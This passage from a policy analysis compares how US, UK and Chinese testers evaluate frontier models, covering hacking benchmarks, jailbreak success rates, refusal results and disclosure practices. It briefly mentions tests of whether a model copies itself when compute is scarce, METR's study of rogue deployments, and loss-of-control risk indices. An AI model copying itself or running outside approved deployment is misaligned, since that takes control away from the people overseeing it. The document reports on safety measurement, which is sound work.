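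The two governments' institutes used different sets of tasks but agree closely about GLM-5.2's hacking ability. METR's result is a useful third opinion because the two institutes are close partners, although it concerns an older model and broader software work. METR ran six DeepSeek and Qwen models eight times each on 131 tasks in mid-2025. It estimated R1-0528's time horizon at 31 minutes (margin of error 13 to 64), compared with 92 minutes (46 to 169) for OpenAI's o3, and the ranges overlap. METR spent only about one working day getting the best performance out of each model, so it may have underrated them.

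V4 Pro's lags of five and eight months do not contradict each other, because UK AISI tested only hacking while CAISI averaged five subjects.

Testers will also differ by chance. In the joint British and American test, NIST reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 took over the simulated network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten, another tester making ten attempts would have about a 35% chance of seeing no successes, and might report that K3 could not take over the network.

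Small choices in the setup also affect scores. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that its developer recommends. In CAISI's evaluation, the model scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning software flaws into working attacks. It scored 24% in the joint test a few days later.

### Different questions, languages and versions

The testers disagree more about safeguards than about ability. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit.

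Both findings on hacking could be right. CAISI's 30 requests openly stated a harmful purpose, whereas a security researcher might have an innocent reason to build an exploit. In biology, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than other Chinese models but many more than American ones. Depending on which of these tests they saw, a reader who saw only one could think GLM-5.2 had respectable safeguards or none.

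The language of a test can change the result just as much. CAISI asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking about politically sensitive subjects in four languages. The model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic. An English-only test would have missed most of this agreement. Better measurement cannot settle which answers are right, because the US and Chinese governments want opposite answers to political questions.

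Testers can also examine different systems under the same name. For its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, without any filters the developers add to their own services. In the tests of safeguards, the American models kept their public filters. This comparison is realistic for a business that wants to run a downloaded model, but it may not fairly represent Z.ai's own chatbot. CAISI warned that tests through the developers' own services could turn out differently. The Chinese filing tests examine the working service, so a model could pass them and still do badly in CAISI's tests without either tester making a mistake.

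Results also go out of date. Three months after the joint test of Kimi K3, Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, a version with further training that *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) described as much better at tasks requiring repeated coding and debugging. The July scores may understate what K3.1 Pro can do. METR's coverage is even thinner. The latest Chinese model in the May 2026 update of its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* was Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025. METR attributes this to limited capacity, and for open models it must also find a hosting company that will not keep its private test tasks.

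There are no results from different testers to compare on dangers inside a company. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR studied rogue deployments using the internal models of four American companies. No Chinese developer has given METR similar access.

### A second opinion from Beijing

Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that worked with Shanghai AI Laboratory on its risk framework, runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises the platform's first report, which covers the third quarter of 2025. The report tracks hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers worldwide, and combines tests of ability and safety into a risk index.

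Concordia's results support CAISI's main finding on security. On a benchmark of 31 jailbreak methods, only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 out of 100. Concordia is based in Beijing and has no obvious reason to favour American companies, so its results are better evidence against the charge that CAISI is biased than anything CAISI could publish itself.

However, Concordia did not find a simple divide between the two countries. The hacking, biology and chemistry risk indices of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell. Loss-of-control risk rose sharply for Grok, an American model, and biological risk rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan.

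Concordia and CAISI also both used Cybench, a benchmark of capture-the-flag exercises. Concordia's highest score was 40, while CAISI gave GPT-5, which Concordia also covered, a score of 73.5. The testers may have used different subsets of the tasks, agent software or limits on attempts, and a score on a public benchmark means little without knowing these settings.

Concordia's independence has limits too. It wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, and three of the eight listed contributors work at Z.ai. The developer's knowledge probably improved the framework, but any future Concordia rating of Z.ai's models would need a second opinion.

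Shanghai AI Laboratory could provide a comparison with American and British testers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports the laboratory's tests of models' hacking ability and of whether a model can copy itself when computing resources are scarce. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), an earlier commentary described the laboratory's methods as converging with American and British ones. The laboratory and CAISI have both used Inspect, UK AISI's software, which should make their results easier to compare.

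### What CAICT's ratings leave out

CAICT's 2025 tests of coding models were similar in subject to CAISI's, since both used attack methods to draw out harmful help. But ChinAI found that CAICT anonymised most of its results, so readers can infer only that at least five of Alibaba's nine models were among the 11 of 15 tested models rated medium or high risk. DeepSeek's two models could have been the two worst or among the four best.

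CAICT's release has no figure comparable to CAISI's 94% for R1-0528. CAICT's ratings agree with foreign tests only in suggesting that attacks succeed against many Chinese models.

### How much developers publish

Developers could help by publishing their own results, but Chinese companies seldom do. SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, found matching safety results for only 31 of 857 model releases (3.6%) by nine developers between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to a Reuters report relayed by China Economic Review. Only nine of the 31 results were available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases.

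The count includes only published tests. Unpublished ones certainly exist, because the results of China's filing tests go to the regulator. For GLM-5.2, according to CAISI, Z.ai published no results on hacking ability, hijacking or safeguards, so only outsiders' figures were available.

Z.ai was more open about its next model, GLM-5.3. In August, it announced that the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would delay releasing the weights by two weeks for more safety work (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

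There appears to be no matching count for American developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies' practices rather than counting how many of their models have published results. It found that five leading American developers had published fuller safety frameworks, though these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and independent audits. American developers routinely publish system cards for their main models, but a count that went back to 2021 and included minor releases might give them a low percentage too. The 3.6% therefore does not show how much worse the Chinese record is.

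### What it would take to accept a foreign test

Governments have a forum for making their tests comparable, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The American Commerce and State departments hosted its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and according to NIST it has published a list of key practices and open questions for evaluation.

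Members have also tested models together, as in the 2025 exercise on fraud and the British and American assessment of Kimi K3. In a joint test, the institutes agree on the prompts, token limits and scoring before they see the results. CAICT does not take part in these tests, so nobody knows whether it would give K3 a similar score.

Chinese experts take part in discussions outside the network. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) sets shared priorities for safety research, and its steering committee includes Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, Andrew Yao and Concordia's Brian Tse alongside Western researchers. Agreeing on priorities is easier than agreeing on test results because no one has to reveal how a particular model performed.

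The American and Chinese governments agreed in May 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, and outside analysts have proposed testing practice as a subject. Testing is a promising topic because each government wants to know what the other's models can do, and they can compare methods without accepting limits on their own industries.

The first difficulty is deciding who should attend. China divides the work among the CAC, TC260 and CAICT, while CnAISDA, its usual representative abroad, does not test models. In the United States, control of CAISI has been moving to the White House.

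The second difficulty is secrecy. CAISI's private questions would lose their value if Chinese developers could train on them, but a Chinese tester has little reason to accept a score based on questions it cannot see.

Open models offer a way around this. Both sides could download the same files, for example one DeepSeek model and OpenAI's gpt-oss, and test them on the same public questions with identical settings. Each could then run its own secret questions and disclose only the scores. Matching results on the public questions would show that their procedures were compatible. If the secret tests also ranked the models in the same order, each side would have some reason to believe the other's results on models it had not tested itself. CAICT would have to name the models, and the testers would have to leave out political content.

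Closed models would remain much harder to cross-check. An American developer is unlikely to give a Chinese ministry an unreleased model without safeguards, and a Chinese developer has similar reasons to refuse CAISI, so each government would have to rely on the other's account of tests it could not repeat.
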